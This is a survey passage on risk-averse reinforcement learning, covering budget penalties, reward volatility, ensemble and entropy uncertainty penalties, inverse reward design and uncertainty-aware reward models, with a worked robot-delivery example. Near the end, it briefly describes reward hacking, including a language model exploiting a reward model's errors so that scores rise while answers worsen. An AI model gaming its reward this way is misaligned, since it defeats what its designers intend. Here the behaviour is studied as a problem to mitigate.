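Ma and Yu's 2016 paper describes one way to do this, which earlier authors had developed for value-at-risk. The state includes the total reward so far, and the agent receives nothing until the end, when it gets 1 if the total has reached the threshold and 0 otherwise. The expected value of that final reward is the probability of success, so an ordinary algorithm can maximise it. *Risk-averse policy optimization via risk-neutral policy optimization* (Bisi, Santambrogio and colleagues, 2022) extends this idea by using an augmented state to turn CVaR, utility functions and the mean-variance objective into ordinary expected-cost problems.

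Jiang, Mai and colleagues, in *Reward Penalties on Augmented States for Solving Richly Constrained RL Effectively* (2024), apply it to penalties. Their state records the cost c that the agent has accumulated, and the designer sets a budget. If the next state costs d, the penalty is

- 0 while c + d is within the budget
- λ(c + d) on the step that exceeds it
- λd on every step after that

Each penalty is divided by γᵗ to cancel the discounting. A trajectory with a total cost of D therefore receives a total penalty of λD if it goes over budget and no penalty if it doesn't. The Lagrangian method applies a penalty of λD to every trajectory.

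The difference affects how large λ has to be. In one example from Jiang and colleagues, the budget is 4 and the agent chooses between a risky option with reward 8 and cost 5 and a safe option with reward 3 and cost 3. The Lagrangian method penalises both options, so choosing the safe one reduces the cost by only 2 but the reward by 5, and λ has to exceed 2.5. With the augmented state, the safe option is not penalised, so λ only has to exceed 1. They prove that a large enough λ always brings the expected cost within the budget, provided that some policy can stay within the budget on every run and no policy uses exactly the full budget every time.

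Suppose the robot with two deliveries has a budget of one fall. A state penalty subtracts λ for each fall. Under the augmented version, the first fall brings no penalty beyond the damage itself, but a second adds a penalty of 2λ. With a high λ, a robot that has already fallen once takes the long route next time, while one that hasn't can still risk the tile, even though both are at the same door and face the same odds.

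If the penalty covers only the amount by which the agent exceeds the budget, the best policy also maximises the return among policies that keep the average overshoot below some limit, which depends on λ. Jiang and colleagues call this a CVaR constraint. It is close to one, but CVaR measures the tail beyond a quantile rather than beyond a budget the designer has fixed.

The penalty was added to two standard algorithms, DQN and SAC, and tested with five runs per experiment. In a grid world with pits and a cost budget of 2, both versions kept the average cost within budget after 1,000 episodes. A competing method earned more reward but incurred over twice the budgeted cost. On two navigation tasks with simulated robots, the SAC version earned the most reward of the methods that stayed within budget. The DQN version relies on the penalty alone, but the SAC version also rules out actions whose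 predicted total cost exceeds the budget, so its results don't show how much the penalty achieves by itself.

### Penalising uneven rewards

Banks also care about what happens on the way to the total. A trading desk that ends the year level after enormous daily swings has caused trouble that the variance of its annual return won't show. Bisi, Sabbioni and colleagues (2019), in *Risk-Averse Trust Region Optimization for Reward-Volatility Reduction*, therefore measure risk by the variance of single-step rewards. If J is the average reward per step, weighted by the discount factor, the *reward volatility* is

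ν² = E[(r − J)²]

with the same weighting, and the agent maximises J − λν². The volatility adds up over steps much as ordinary reward does, so standard policy-gradient algorithms need only modest changes to handle it. In episodes of fixed length, ordinary agents trained on r − β′r² should be able to find the best trade-offs between return and volatility, although the designer can't know in advance which β′ corresponds to a given λ.

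Reducing the volatility also limits the variance of the return:

Var(G) ≤ ν²/(1 − γ)²

Under this bound, the return's variance can be up to 100 times the volatility at γ = 0.9. It reaches that limit if the rewards in an episode all rise and fall together. If they vary independently around the same average, the variance is only about 5 times the volatility. Low variance in the return doesn't guarantee low volatility, since large gains and losses can cancel and leave the return constant.

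Reward volatility does not reflect any connection between steps. If each delivery counts as one step and penalties are left out, the reward is either 10 or −20, with a variance of 81. Over two deliveries, these variances add up to 162 in both the office and the warehouse, but the variance of the total reward is 162 in the office and 324 in the warehouse. An agent that penalises reward volatility is therefore as indifferent between the two buildings as one with a state penalty.

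Bisi and colleagues illustrate their measure with two courses of action that both return exactly 0. The rewards along one swing much more widely, so its volatility is 100 times higher, and the agent avoids it. Nothing in this example is random, though. Cacciamani, Daluiso and colleagues (2026), in *Time-inhomogeneous volatility aversion for financial applications of reinforcement learning*, object that a sequence of rewards known in advance is not risky in any financially meaningful sense, however uneven it is. They compare each reward with the average for its own step, r̄ᵢ, instead of one average for the whole episode:

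ς² = E[Σ γⁱ⁻¹ (rᵢ − r̄ᵢ)²]

A fixed schedule of rewards then has no risk. For episodes of fixed length, the new measure still bounds the variance of the return. Without discounting, the bound is the number of steps times ς². For the robot's two deliveries, the bound is 324, which equals the variance of the return in the warehouse.

In their simplest test, an episode has two steps. The agent picks a number a, the first reward comes from a normal distribution with mean a and standard deviation |a|, and the second reward brings the return to exactly 1. Any measure based only on the return therefore has the same value for every a. Reward volatility is lowest at a = 1/4, a compromise between removing the randomness and splitting the total evenly. The new measure is lowest at a = 0, where the rewards are certain to be 0 and then 1.

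The same difference appears in the more practical problem of selling a million shares over five days. Selling quickly depresses the price, but selling slowly leaves the trader exposed to the market for longer. A very risk-averse trader should therefore sell everything at once. Under the old measure, the agent did not do this at any level of risk aversion, because a large loss on the first day made its daily results uneven. Under the new one, it moved from selling equal amounts each day when indifferent to risk to selling everything at once when extremely risk-averse.

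The new measure works less well when the length of the episode is random. Cacciamani and colleagues tried it in a grid world where reaching the goal gives a reward of 35, red cells give −35 and every other step gives −1, for up to 35 steps. At moderate risk aversion, the agent passed through a narrow gap between red cells and then made two unnecessary moves before entering the goal. It probably did this because chance delays made an early arrival unreliable, so its target for that step was low and a reward of 35 would have counted as a large deviation. Two variants with smaller penalties for better-than-expected rewards still produced unnecessary moves.

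At high risk aversion, the agent headed straight for a red cell. Cacciamani and colleagues consider this reasonable, since wandering safely for 35 steps would give an equally low return, and occasionally a lower one. A designer who used red cells to represent pits would disagree. An almost certain fall has almost no variance, so the reward for falling, including any state penalty, has to deter the agent.

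## Penalising uncertainty about which action is best

A decision penalty requires a measure of how unsure the agent is. The environment and the task reward don't provide one, so designers have to compute it from the agent itself. They can train several value functions, or several models of the environment, and measure how much their predictions differ. They can also measure how random the agent's policy is.

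These signals can differ widely between agents that expect the same reward. Robots A and B both put the chance of a pit at 0.2. A has counted pits over thousands of deliveries, while B can't tell whether the chance is 0 or 0.4. Robot C has five models of the building and gives them equal weight. In four of them the tile is always sound, and in the fifth there is always a pit under it. C's estimate is also 0.2, but C could learn whether the pit is always there by checking once.

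### Disagreement among value estimates

Suppose an agent has N value functions, Q₁ to Q_N. For each action it computes their mean and standard deviation,

Q̄(s, a) = (1/N) Σ Qᵢ(s, a)

σ(s, a) = √[(1/N) Σ (Qᵢ(s, a) − Q̄(s, a))²]

and it picks the action with the highest Q̄ − κσ. Each value function starts from different random weights and often learns from its own random sample of the data. The estimates then end up close together where data are plentiful and far apart where data are scarce, as *Uncertainty-Aware Rank-One MIMO Q Network Framework for Accelerated Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains. The main practical drawback is the computing cost of training a whole ensemble.

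Some widely used algorithms contain such a penalty without calling it one. TD3 and SAC, two standard methods for tasks with continuous actions, train two value functions and use the lower estimate, because learned values tend to be too high. Nauman and Cygan (2023), in *On the Theory of Risk-Aware Agents*, recall an identity that shows what this does:

min(Q₁, Q₂) = ½(Q₁ + Q₂) − ½|Q₁ − Q₂|

The first term is the mean of the two estimates and the second is their standard deviation, so taking the minimum is the same as setting κ to 1. The agent learns from these lowered values at every step, so the penalties accumulate. The gap between the penalised and unpenalised value of a state is proportional to the disagreement the agent can expect from that state onward, with later disagreement discounted.

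SAC-N extends the idea to the lowest of N estimates. *Epistemic Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that SAC-N often needs a large ensemble to perform stably, and that a successor called EDAC improved the uncertainty estimates by adding a term that encourages the value functions to differ. This improvement points to a weakness of the whole approach. Value functions with the same design and much the same data can make the same mistake, so they can agree and still be wrong.

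The size of σ also varies from task to task. *UNIQ* (2026) trains its agent towards the ensemble's mean value minus κσ, so it first calibrates σ for each task.

Value functions can differ widely in their estimates and still agree on which action is best. If one value function rates two actions at 10 and 5 and another rates them at 30 and 25, the standard deviation is 10 for both actions, yet both functions rate the first action 5 higher. In *Uncertainty-sensitive Learning and Planning with Ensembles*, Miłoś, Kuciński and colleagues (2019) describe a signal that is closer to uncertainty about the best action. Each value function votes for the action it rates highest, and the agent takes the action with the most votes. An even split means the best action is in doubt. They suggest that voting may also help in states where some action is dangerous, for example because it can't be undone.

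### Why the robot stops looking

Robot C's five models give five values for each plan:

| Plan | Value in the four models without a pit | Value in the model with a pit | Mean | Standard deviation | Penalised value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Look first | 9 | 4 | 8 | 2 | 8 − 2κ |
| Long route | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Short route | 10 | −20 | 4 | 12 | 4 − 12κ |

At small κ, the penalty works as intended. It is six times as large for crossing blind as for looking, and looking remains the best plan. But above κ = 1.5, looking is worth less than 5, so the robot takes the long route without checking the tile.

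It does so because the payoff of looking is uncertain. Looking is worth 9 if the tile is sound and 4 if it isn't, and the penalty counts that spread in full. But the robot will know whether the tile is sound before it has to commit to a route, so this uncertainty can't lead it into a mistake. The formula doesn't distinguish between not yet knowing what a check will reveal and acting without knowing.

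Robot B's two models are closer together. Its penalised values are 8 − κ for looking and 4 − 6κ for the short route, and it chooses to look as long as κ is below 3. Robot A has no disagreement to penalise, so it chooses to look whatever the value of κ.

Taking the minimum doesn't help robot C. The lowest values are 4 for looking, 5 for the long route and −20 for the short route, the same as with κ = 2, so it again takes the long route without looking. Voting does worse. The four models without a pit rate the short route highest and the fifth rates the long route highest, so the robot crosses the tile without looking. No model votes for looking, because each is certain about the tile and so assigns no value to checking it. The vote also ignores how much worse the short route is under the fifth model.

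### Disagreement among environment models

An agent that plans with a learned model can measure uncertainty earlier, in the predictions themselves. Given M models f₁ to f_M that predict the next state, *Deep Reinforcement Learning* takes their mean prediction μ and defines the uncertainty as

u(s, a) = (1/M) Σ ‖fₘ(s, a) − μ(s, a)‖²

This works if the models' predictions converge within the data and diverge outside it, which is how *Dyna-Style Safety Augmented Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes the idea. However, that method confines simulated experience to states and actions where the models are certain enough, rather than penalising the agent for uncertainty.

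Published methods differ in what they compute from such an ensemble. MOPO, the offline algorithm from the first section, uses the largest standard deviation that any single model predicts. A related method, MOReL, uses the largest gap between the models' average predictions. The three robots show how much this matters. If a fall counts as 1 and a safe crossing as 0, the signals for stepping on the tile are:

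| Signal | Robot A | Robot B | Robot C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Largest standard deviation within one model | 0.40 | 0.49 | 0 |
| Largest gap between two models | 0 | 0.40 | 1 |
| Standard deviation between models | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| Standard deviation overall | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 |

A penalty based on the first row would fall on A, which has nothing left to learn, but not on C. A penalty based on the second row would do the reverse. The overall figure combines the spread within the models with the spread between them, and it is the same for all three robots. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) notes that ensemble variance mixes aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty in this way, and that researchers have interpreted penalties of this type as penalties on one, the other or both.

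A designer who wants steady results may be happy to penalise both. *Nonparametric Variance-Penalized Actor-Critic* (2026) subtracts an estimate of the variance of the return during Q-learning. In a small grid world, a penalty weight of 0.1 reduced that variance from about 3,000 to about 500, while the average return stayed at roughly 35 to 40. A weight of 0.3 lowered the variance further but slightly reduced the return, because the agent avoided a risky region more than it needed to. A second version estimates the variance from an ensemble. It took longer to have an effect because the ensemble's members first had to diverge enough for the penalty to be informative. Much of the variance comes from chance in the environment, so this penalty doesn't fade as the agent gains experience.

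*Towards Optimism-Pessimism Trade-off in Model-based Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (2026) raises two further problems. Outside the data, the estimated uncertainty may not match the model's real errors, especially if the data cover little of the environment. A fixed penalty weight may also restrict exploration if the agent later keeps learning in the real environment. The paper's method, HiP3, treats predicted return and uncertainty as separate objectives and trains a range of policies that balance them differently. This avoids choosing one weight at the start, but the policies still depend on the same imperfect estimates.

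Prediction variance also doesn't measure whether the uncertainty has consequences. If the models' predictions differ on whether a door along the corridor will be open, the penalty applies even if the robot never uses that door.

### Planning away from the unknown

*Risk Sensitive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning using Uncertainty Guided Planning* (Radic Webster and Flach, 2021) applies the penalty to whole sequences of actions. The planner draws 200 random sequences of ten actions and simulates each from twelve copies of the current state. Each copy follows one model from an ensemble of four for the whole simulation. The planner keeps the 30% of sequences with the highest scores, draws new sequences that resemble them and repeats this for five rounds. The agent then takes the first action of the resulting plan and plans again.

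The score of a sequence is its total predicted reward minus βω, where ω is the average of

σ² / σ̄²

over all steps and all variables that describe the state. Here σ² is the variance of a prediction across the twelve copies, and σ̄² is the usual variance for that variable at that many steps ahead. Predictions drift apart the further ahead they reach, so without the division the last steps of a plan would dominate the penalty. The planner therefore penalises sequences that send the copies unusually far apart. CARL, by contrast, penalised only the sequences in which its models predicted a catastrophe.

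The main test used Cartpole, a simulation in which a cart balances a pole. Radic Webster and Flach collected data from random actions, deleted every transition in which the pole leaned more than 6° to one side, and trained the models on the rest. With the penalty, the agent spent less time at the deleted angles, although no instruction prohibited them, and its results varied less from run to run. It also earned less reward than without the penalty, but the paper shows this reduction only in plots of three runs each and doesn't quantify it.

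The deleted angles were missing from the data but not dangerous in themselves, so the experiment shows only that the penalty keeps an agent in familiar states. This makes the agent safer only if the dangers lie in the unfamiliar ones.

### From one step to the whole return

Disagreement about the next state is local, but a decision depends on the return. *The Uncertainty Bellman Equation and Exploration* (2017) connected the two with a formula that passes uncertainty back from later states to earlier ones, much as Q-learning passes back reward. Its solution is an upper bound on the variance of the agent's value estimates. Luis, Bottero and colleagues (2023), in *Model-Based Epistemic Variance of Values for Risk-Aware Policy Optimization*, derived a version that, under certain assumptions, gives the variance exactly:

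U(s) = γ²u(s) + γ² Σ π(a|s) · p̄(s′|s, a) · U(s′)

U(s) is the variance of the state's value across the models the agent considers possible, and p̄ is the average of those models' transition probabilities. The sum runs over actions and next states, and u(s) is the local uncertainty that the current step adds. *Model-Based Uncertainty in Value Functions* (2023) gives the same equation for action values.

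The discount factor is squared because multiplying a quantity by γ multiplies its variance by γ². Suppose the variance is 36 when robot B is about to step on the tile, so the standard deviation is 6. With γ = 0.9, the standard deviation is 5.4 one step earlier and 4.9 two steps earlier, at the door. The standard deviation for a distant tile therefore shrinks at the same rate as the value of a distant reward.

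Luis and colleagues calculate the local uncertainty by taking the total variance of the next state's value under the average model and subtracting the average of the variances that the individual models predict. For the short route, the total is 144 for all three robots. The individual models' variances average 144 for robot A, 108 for B and 0 for C, so the local uncertainty is 0, 36 and 144. A therefore receives no penalty and C the largest, which is right for a penalty on ignorance.

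Earlier versions used a larger local term. In a toy example from the paper, the agent knows only that the chance of moving from the start to a particular later state is 0.6 or 0.7, and the value of that later state has a variance of 25. The older equation passes back 0.65 × 25 = 16.25 and adds a local uncertainty of 5, which gives 21.3, about 36% above the true variance of 15.7. The estimate is too high because only 60% or 70% of the later state's value feeds into the value of the start, and taking a fraction of a quantity multiplies its variance by the square of that fraction. The exact equation also passes back 16.25 but adds a local uncertainty of −0.6. The two versions agree if both the environment and the policy are deterministic.

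Passing back variances can give a smaller total penalty than subtracting a penalty at every step. Suppose a plan has 25 steps, each adding independent uncertainty with a standard deviation of 2, and there is no discounting. Penalties of 2κ at each step add up to 50κ. The variances add up to 100, so the standard deviation of the whole return is 10 and the penalty is 10κ. Luis and colleagues mention the same problem with exploration bonuses, which can add up to a severe overestimate of an action's value.

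The exact result assumes that the agent's uncertainty about each state-action pair is independent of its uncertainty about every other pair, and that no state occurs twice in an episode. Adding the time step to the state satisfies the second assumption, but the first often fails in practice. If robot B makes two deliveries across tiles that share the same unknown pit probability, and a fall doesn't prevent the second delivery, the true variance of its value is 144. The equation gives 36 + 36 = 72 because it treats the tiles' pit probabilities as independent.

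### Experiments with propagated uncertainty

Luis and colleagues choose the policy that maximises

Q̄ + λ√U

where, unlike elsewhere in this report's formulas, λ can have either sign. A negative λ is a decision penalty with κ = −λ, and a positive one rewards the agent for exploring what it doesn't know.

They tested the bonus first, in grid worlds where an agent can easily miss the main reward. In DeepSea, the agent moves down one row per step and chooses left or right each time. Every move right carries a small penalty, and only an agent that always goes right reaches the reward of 1 in the far corner. The probability of reaching it with random moves halves with each extra row. Over 1,000 episodes, the agent using the exact equation found the reward soonest and lost the least reward overall, ahead of the one using the older equation. The exact equation also did best in a building of seven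 rooms, where the agent can return to the same cell and the assumptions behind the equation don't hold. The plain variance of the ensemble's values did much worse there because it overestimated the uncertainty and took more episodes to reduce it.

For larger tasks they had to give up the exact equation, because when neural networks estimated the values, the local term was often only about 0.001, too small for another network to learn from. They replaced the local term with the variance of the ensemble's Q-values and passed that back, which again gives an upper bound. With this version as a bonus, the agent outperformed the alternatives in four of six simulated control tasks with rare rewards.

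As a penalty, it scored an average of 70.2 on 12 sets of recorded data from simulated walking and running robots, against 66.8 for MOPO in the researchers' own implementation and 79.3 for CBOP, the best method in the comparison. In that test the agent also took the lower of two value estimates. Without this step it scored 70.4, so the uncertainty penalty was enough by itself on average, although taking the lower estimate made training more stable. The results support passing uncertainty back through time, but the evidence for the exact equation comes only from the grid worlds.

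### Policy entropy

The third signal needs no ensemble. The entropy of a policy in state s is

H(π(·|s)) = −Σ π(a|s) · log π(a|s)

The entropy of the agent's action probabilities is 0 when the agent always takes the same action, 0.69 when it chooses evenly between two and 1.10 when it chooses evenly among three. The agent can compute this entropy directly from those probabilities.

Entropy measures how random the choice is, not how much the agent knows. A robot that always crosses without looking receives no penalty, even if it has never seen the tile before. A robot that knows two routes are equally good and picks between them at random receives a penalty of 0.69κ.

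None of the three delivery plans involves random choices, so each has zero entropy. A penalty on policy entropy therefore leaves their ranking unchanged, with looking at 8, the long route at 5 and the short route at 4. In any fully observed environment with an ordinary reward, some policy without random choices is already optimal, and it remains optimal because it incurs no penalty.

Standard maximum-entropy methods such as SAC do the opposite, adding αH to the reward at each step. For a single choice between plans, the best policy then picks each plan with probability proportional to exp(value/α). At α = 1, the robot looks first on 94% of deliveries. At α = 5, it looks first on 50% and crosses blind on 22%, so it falls into the pit on about 4.5% of deliveries. Its average return in the worst 4% of deliveries is then −20, compared with 4 for a robot that always looks first.

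Ashlag, Koren and colleagues (2025) prove in *State Entropy Regularization for Robust Reinforcement Learning* that, for an entropy bonus of any size, there is an environment where the best policy with the bonus has a CVaR lower by any chosen amount than the best policy without it. This can happen because the bonus favours varied behaviour even when some of the outcomes are disastrous. The proof shows only that such environments exist, not how often an entropy bonus does harm in practice.

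The bonus has shown benefits as well as drawbacks in experiments. Hosseinkhan Boucher, Semeraro and Mathelin (2025), in *Evidence on the Regularisation Properties of Maximum-Entropy Reinforcement Learning*, found that policies trained with the bonus on chaotic systems were robust to noise in the agent's observations. Zhang, Chang and Gao (2025), in *When Maximum Entropy Misleads Policy Optimization*, also found that it helps exploration and robustness, but showed that it can make learning fail on control tasks that require precise actions.

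### Predictable trajectories and robust ones

A policy's randomness is only one reason an agent's path may be hard to predict. In *Predictable Reinforcement Learning Dynamics through Entropy Rate Minimization*, Jarne Ornia, Delimpaltadakis and colleagues (2023) penalise the entropy of the whole trajectory so that people and other machines can anticipate where a robot will go. The agent maximises its expected return minus k times the *entropy rate*, which is the average entropy per step of the states it passes through.

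This quantity depends on the policy, which makes it awkward to use as a reward. For training, they replace it with the entropy of the next state once the agent has chosen an action u in state x:

s(x, u) = −Σ P(x, u, y) · log P(x, u, y)

where P(x, u, y) is the probability of moving to state y. This leaves out the randomness of the agent's own choices. They prove that some deterministic policy minimises this substitute, and that any such policy also minimises the true entropy rate. The agent learns a model of the environment and estimates the entropy from the size of the model's prediction errors. Early in training these errors also reflect how little the model has learned, but in the long run the penalty measures randomness in the environment.

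In a simulated highway, the method produced slower and steadier driving than PPO, the standard algorithm on which it builds:

| Agent | Reward per episode | Episode length | Average speed | Entropy rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | 18.88 | 24.41 | 5.62 | −0.88 |
| With penalty, k = 0.1 | 21.05 | 28.56 | 5.11 | −1.43 |
| With penalty, k = 1 | 20.89 | 29.61 | 5.05 | −1.51 |

(Entropy can be negative when the state is continuous. A lower number means a more predictable path.) The penalised agents stopped overtaking. They earned less reward per step because the task rewards speed, but their episodes lasted longer, so their total reward was higher. At a roundabout, the same penalty made the agent drive fast, which an observer might find predictable but would not call cautious. The roundabout was the main source of unpredictability, so the agent kept a constant high speed to get through it as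 quickly as possible.

The robot example shows the same gap between predictable and safe. Whether robot A looks first or crosses blind, there are two possible outcomes, with probabilities of 0.8 and 0.2 and an entropy of 0.5. If the penalty is k times the total entropy of a delivery, looking is worth 8 − 0.5k and crossing blind is worth 4 − 0.5k, so above k = 6 the robot takes the long route. The penalty is the same whether the robot risks seeing a pit or falling into one, and there would be no penalty for walking into a pit that was certain to be there.

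Jarne Ornia and colleagues acknowledge that low entropy isn't desirable in every task, and the results of Ashlag and colleagues show one reason. An agent that always follows the same path is easy to predict, but a single obstacle can stop it. Ashlag and colleagues trained agents in an empty grid and then placed a large wall in it. Agents trained with a bonus for spreading their visits over many states reached the goal more often than agents trained with a bonus for random actions or with no bonus. Random actions tend to produce small variations on one route, whereas a bonus for spreading visits encourages the agent to learn several routes. When the obstacles were small and scattered, both bonuses helped, and the one for random actions helped slightly more.

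The bonus on states is harder to estimate because the agent has to compare many episodes to find out how widely it spreads its visits. With too few episodes per estimate, this bonus could leave the agent less robust than a bonus for random actions would. With only one episode per estimate, the agent can score well by repeating the longest possible path to the goal in every episode.

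## Penalising uncertainty about the reward itself

So far the robot has been unsure which outcome it would get, but it can also be unsure what an outcome is worth. Suppose the short route now crosses a strip of red floor that nobody considered when setting up the robot. The robot knows it will roll over the strip and deliver the parcel, but it doesn't know whether the strip is wet paint or a lane that the owner wants robots to use.

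A robot that keeps crossing a suspect tile eventually learns how often there is a pit, but it can cross wet paint a thousand times without learning that anyone minds. Its uncertainty about the reward shrinks only when it learns more about what the designer wants. Until then, a decision penalty for crossing the red floor stays in place, just as a state penalty would.

### The stated reward as evidence

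Designers write reward functions with particular surroundings in mind. In *Inverse Reward Design* (2017), Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues give the example of Alice, an engineer who wants a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps that contain only dirt, grass and targets. Later the robot encounters lava. Alice's reward has no penalty for lava, so a robot that follows it literally will drive through the lava if that is the shortest way.

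Their method treats the stated reward as a clue to the intended one. It describes a trajectory by its features φ, such as the number of steps on each kind of ground, and its reward is w · φ, where w holds a weight for each feature. Alice writes down weights w̃, which may differ from the weights w she really has in mind. The method assumes that the weights she writes lead to good behaviour *on the training maps*, judged by w. If φ̃ is the average of the features when the robot follows w̃ on those maps, the probability of each candidate w is

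P(w | w̃) ∝ P(w) · exp(β w · φ̃) / Z(w)

Here P(w) is the robot's prior, and β reflects how good Alice is at designing rewards. Z(w) sums the same exponential over every reward she could have written, so a candidate doesn't become more probable just by rating all behaviour highly. Computing Z(w) exactly would require solving a planning problem for each of those rewards, so Hadfield-Menell and colleagues approximate it.

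If the robot avoids grass in training, candidates that favour grass become less likely. But the training maps have no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero whatever Alice writes. If the prior treats the weights as independent, the robot learns nothing about the lava weight.

### Why averaging doesn't avoid the lava

For the parcel robot, a delivery is worth 10 and the long route subtracts 5, as before. Let the red floor be worth either −10 or +10, with equal probability:

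| Route | Value if red floor is −10 | Value if red floor is +10 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the red floor | 0 | 20 | 10 | 0 | 100 |
| Long | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 0 |

A robot that maximises the average reward crosses the red floor. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that averaging over reward functions is the same as planning with the average reward function. That function gives the red floor a weight of 0, as if the designer had never thought about it, so working out the probabilities makes no difference to what the robot does.

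A robot that averages over possible rewards can avoid the red floor if it starts out pessimistic. If it believes there is an 80% chance that the red floor is worth −10, the short route is worth 4 on average, so the robot goes round. But then the caution comes from the prior, and the designer has to choose one that is pessimistic about anything unfamiliar.

A penalty on variance works even when the prior is uniform. The short route is worth 10 − 100κ, so the robot takes the long route when κ is above 0.05. Planning for the worst case has the same effect. The robot samples reward functions from its probability distribution, scores each plan by its lowest value under any of them, and picks the plan with the highest score.

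Hadfield-Menell and colleagues planned for the worst case in two ways. One version picks a single worst reward function for the whole trajectory, and the other picks a new one at every step. The step-by-step version is more pessimistic. If a route crosses one red tile and one blue tile, and exactly one of the colours is bad, it treats both as bad. But it was much more robust in their tests. They suggest this is because, for each kind of ground, it needs only one sampled function that gives that ground a low weight, whereas the other version needs a single function that gives every kind a low weight.

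In their experiments, lava covered 5% of the test map. The cautious robot reliably avoided the lava when it had a feature for lava. The results were similar when it saw only 50 raw numbers per square and Alice had fitted her reward to those numbers without thinking of lava. All methods did worse when her reward depended on a classifier that could label squares only as dirt, grass or target, since it could mistake lava for a target.

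The same caution helped against *reward hacking*, in which an agent earns a high reward in a way the designer didn't intend. In one test, the robot had two sensors that always agreed in training. On the test map, one sensor classified some squares as grass while the other classified them as a target. Alice's reward relied on one sensor, but a reward based on the other would have worked equally well in training. The cautious robot therefore went to a target that both sensors recognised.

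### Rewards have no natural zero

Both kinds of caution have a flaw that averaging doesn't share. The designer could record the red floor as 0 for a route that crosses it and −1 for a route that goes round. This only subtracts 1 from the count on every route, so under each reward function the difference between the routes stays the same. The table, however, becomes:

| Route | Value if red floor is −10 | Value if red floor is +10 | Average | Worst case | Variance |
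|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short, over the red floor | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 0 |
| Long | 15 | −5 | 5 | −5 | 100 |

Now the worst-case planner crosses the red floor, and so does a planner with a variance penalty of any size. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* describes an extreme case in which the designer shifts the features so that one option has zero for all of them. The worst-case planner then chooses that option unless the alternative is better under *every* sampled reward function. The zero point of a feature is usually arbitrary, so it shouldn't determine what the robot does.

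Hadfield-Menell and colleagues propose measuring rewards relative to a reference. For each sampled reward function, the planner subtracts the reference's value before it looks for the worst case. The paper compares three references.

The first is the robot's starting state, which gets the value 0 under every reward function. A very uncertain robot then tends to stay where it is. This is sensible if the starting state is safe, but a robot that started on the red floor would treat the ordinary floor as risky.

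The second is the average of the features in training. With it, the robot falls back on behaving much as it would have in training. The parcel robot never crossed red floor in training, so it takes the long route under either way of counting.

The third compares each trajectory with all the others, by subtracting

c = log ∫ exp(w · φ(ξ)) dξ

where the integral runs over all possible trajectories ξ. With only the parcel robot's two routes, c is about 5 if the red floor is bad and about 20 if it is good. At worst, the short route then scores −5 and the long route −15, so the robot crosses. This reference treats a missed bonus as a loss, and missing out on a good red floor reduces the reward by 15, while crossing a bad one reduces it by only 5.

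The training average worked best in their comparison. They attribute this to the similarity between the test and training maps, and expect the best reference to depend on the situation. No reference is neutral, because choosing one means deciding what the robot should do by default.

Even with a good reference, the robot avoids whatever is unfamiliar, good or bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that it would avoid a giant pot of gold. If the red floor is really worth +10, the parcel robot loses 15 in reward on every delivery by going round it.

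### The robot that stays near its start

*Risk-Averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (Liampas, 2023) compared several levels of caution on a 12 × 12 grid. The agent asked questions about the reward, so its uncertainty shrank over time. Each question offered several reward functions, and for each of several environments, a simulated human chose the one that worked best.

Two versions of the planner subtracted the variance of each square's reward, with a coefficient of 1 or 100. Two others used the lowest reward that any of 10 or 100 sampled reward functions gave each square. Subtracting the variance with a coefficient of 1 gave the best results for both reward and certainty, and reached the best policy soonest.

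The robot preferred to stay close to its start when the penalty coefficient was 100 or when it used the worst of 100 samples. At that coefficient, a square that is equally likely to be worth 1 or −1 brings a penalty of 100, which few goals can offset. Increasing the number of samples has a similar effect to increasing the coefficient. If one reward function in 50 rates a square as terrible, 10 samples include at least one such function about 18% of the time, and 100 samples about 87% of the time.

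Liampas calls this problem "blindness to success" and describes a worse version. If the penalty coefficient is high enough and the robot is uncertain about the reward for every useful action, it could choose a harmful action because it is certain of that action's reward.

While the agent was still unsure of the reward, even the cautious planner's best setting got much less reward than a planner that maximised the average. The gap closed abruptly once the agent was almost certain, which took between one and six questions in the main experiments. When each new batch of environments introduced unfamiliar features, the cautious planner's variance at the point of greatest uncertainty was about half the averaging planner's. Learning was easier than it would be in practice, because a program that knew the true reward answered the questions in place of a human. Liampas notes that a real person doesn't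 know the true reward function and would find it hard to judge one from its weights.

### Reward models for language models

Nobody can write a formula for a good answer to an arbitrary question, so reinforcement learning from human feedback uses a *reward model*, which learns to score any answer from people's choices between pairs of answers. The language model is then trained to get high scores. If this training goes on too long, the language model can start to exploit the reward model's mistakes, so the scores keep rising while the answers get worse.

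A standard reward model sets the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at

1 / (1 + exp(−(r_A − r_B)))

These scores have no natural zero either, because only the difference between them matters. Suppose one reward model gives A a score of 5 and B a score of 4, while another gives A 5 and B 6. A and B have the same average score, but the models disagree only about B, so a penalty on disagreement favours A. Subtracting 2 from both of the second model's scores changes none of its predictions, but the models then disagree only about A, so the penalty favours B.

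Sun, Cheng and colleagues (2025), in *Probabilistic Uncertain Reward Model*, use a single reward model that gives each answer a mean score μ and a standard deviation σ. They don't use σ itself as the uncertainty, because a given spread matters less when the mean scores are far apart. Instead they measure how much the answer's score distribution overlaps with those of other answers. For two answers the overlap is

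√[2σ₁σ₂ / (σ₁² + σ₂²)] · exp[−(μ₁ − μ₂)² / (4(σ₁² + σ₂²))]

which is 1 for identical distributions and close to 0 for distributions that are far apart. The uncertainty u is the average overlap with many recent answers, and the language model trains on μ − κu (the paper writes λ for the weight).

The uncertainty estimate u rose as the researchers reversed more of the human choices in the training data, until half were reversed, then fell as the data more consistently favoured the reversed preference. It was also higher for mathematics, legal questions, Chinese and Japanese than for ordinary chat. An ensemble of five standard reward models showed neither pattern. The penalty therefore covers both inconsistent human judgements and unfamiliar material.

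The main experiment trained a small language model, Qwen2.5-3B, with various reward models. A larger AI model, GPT-4o-mini, judged its answers against those of GPT-4o:

| Score used in training | Step with the best win rate | Best win rate (%) |
|---|---|---|
| One standard reward model | 640 | 49.1 |
| Average of five | 896 | 47.0 |
| Lowest of five | 896 | 50.3 |
| Average of five minus 0.5 × variance | 896 | 47.8 |
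| μ − 10u | 960 | 54.7 |

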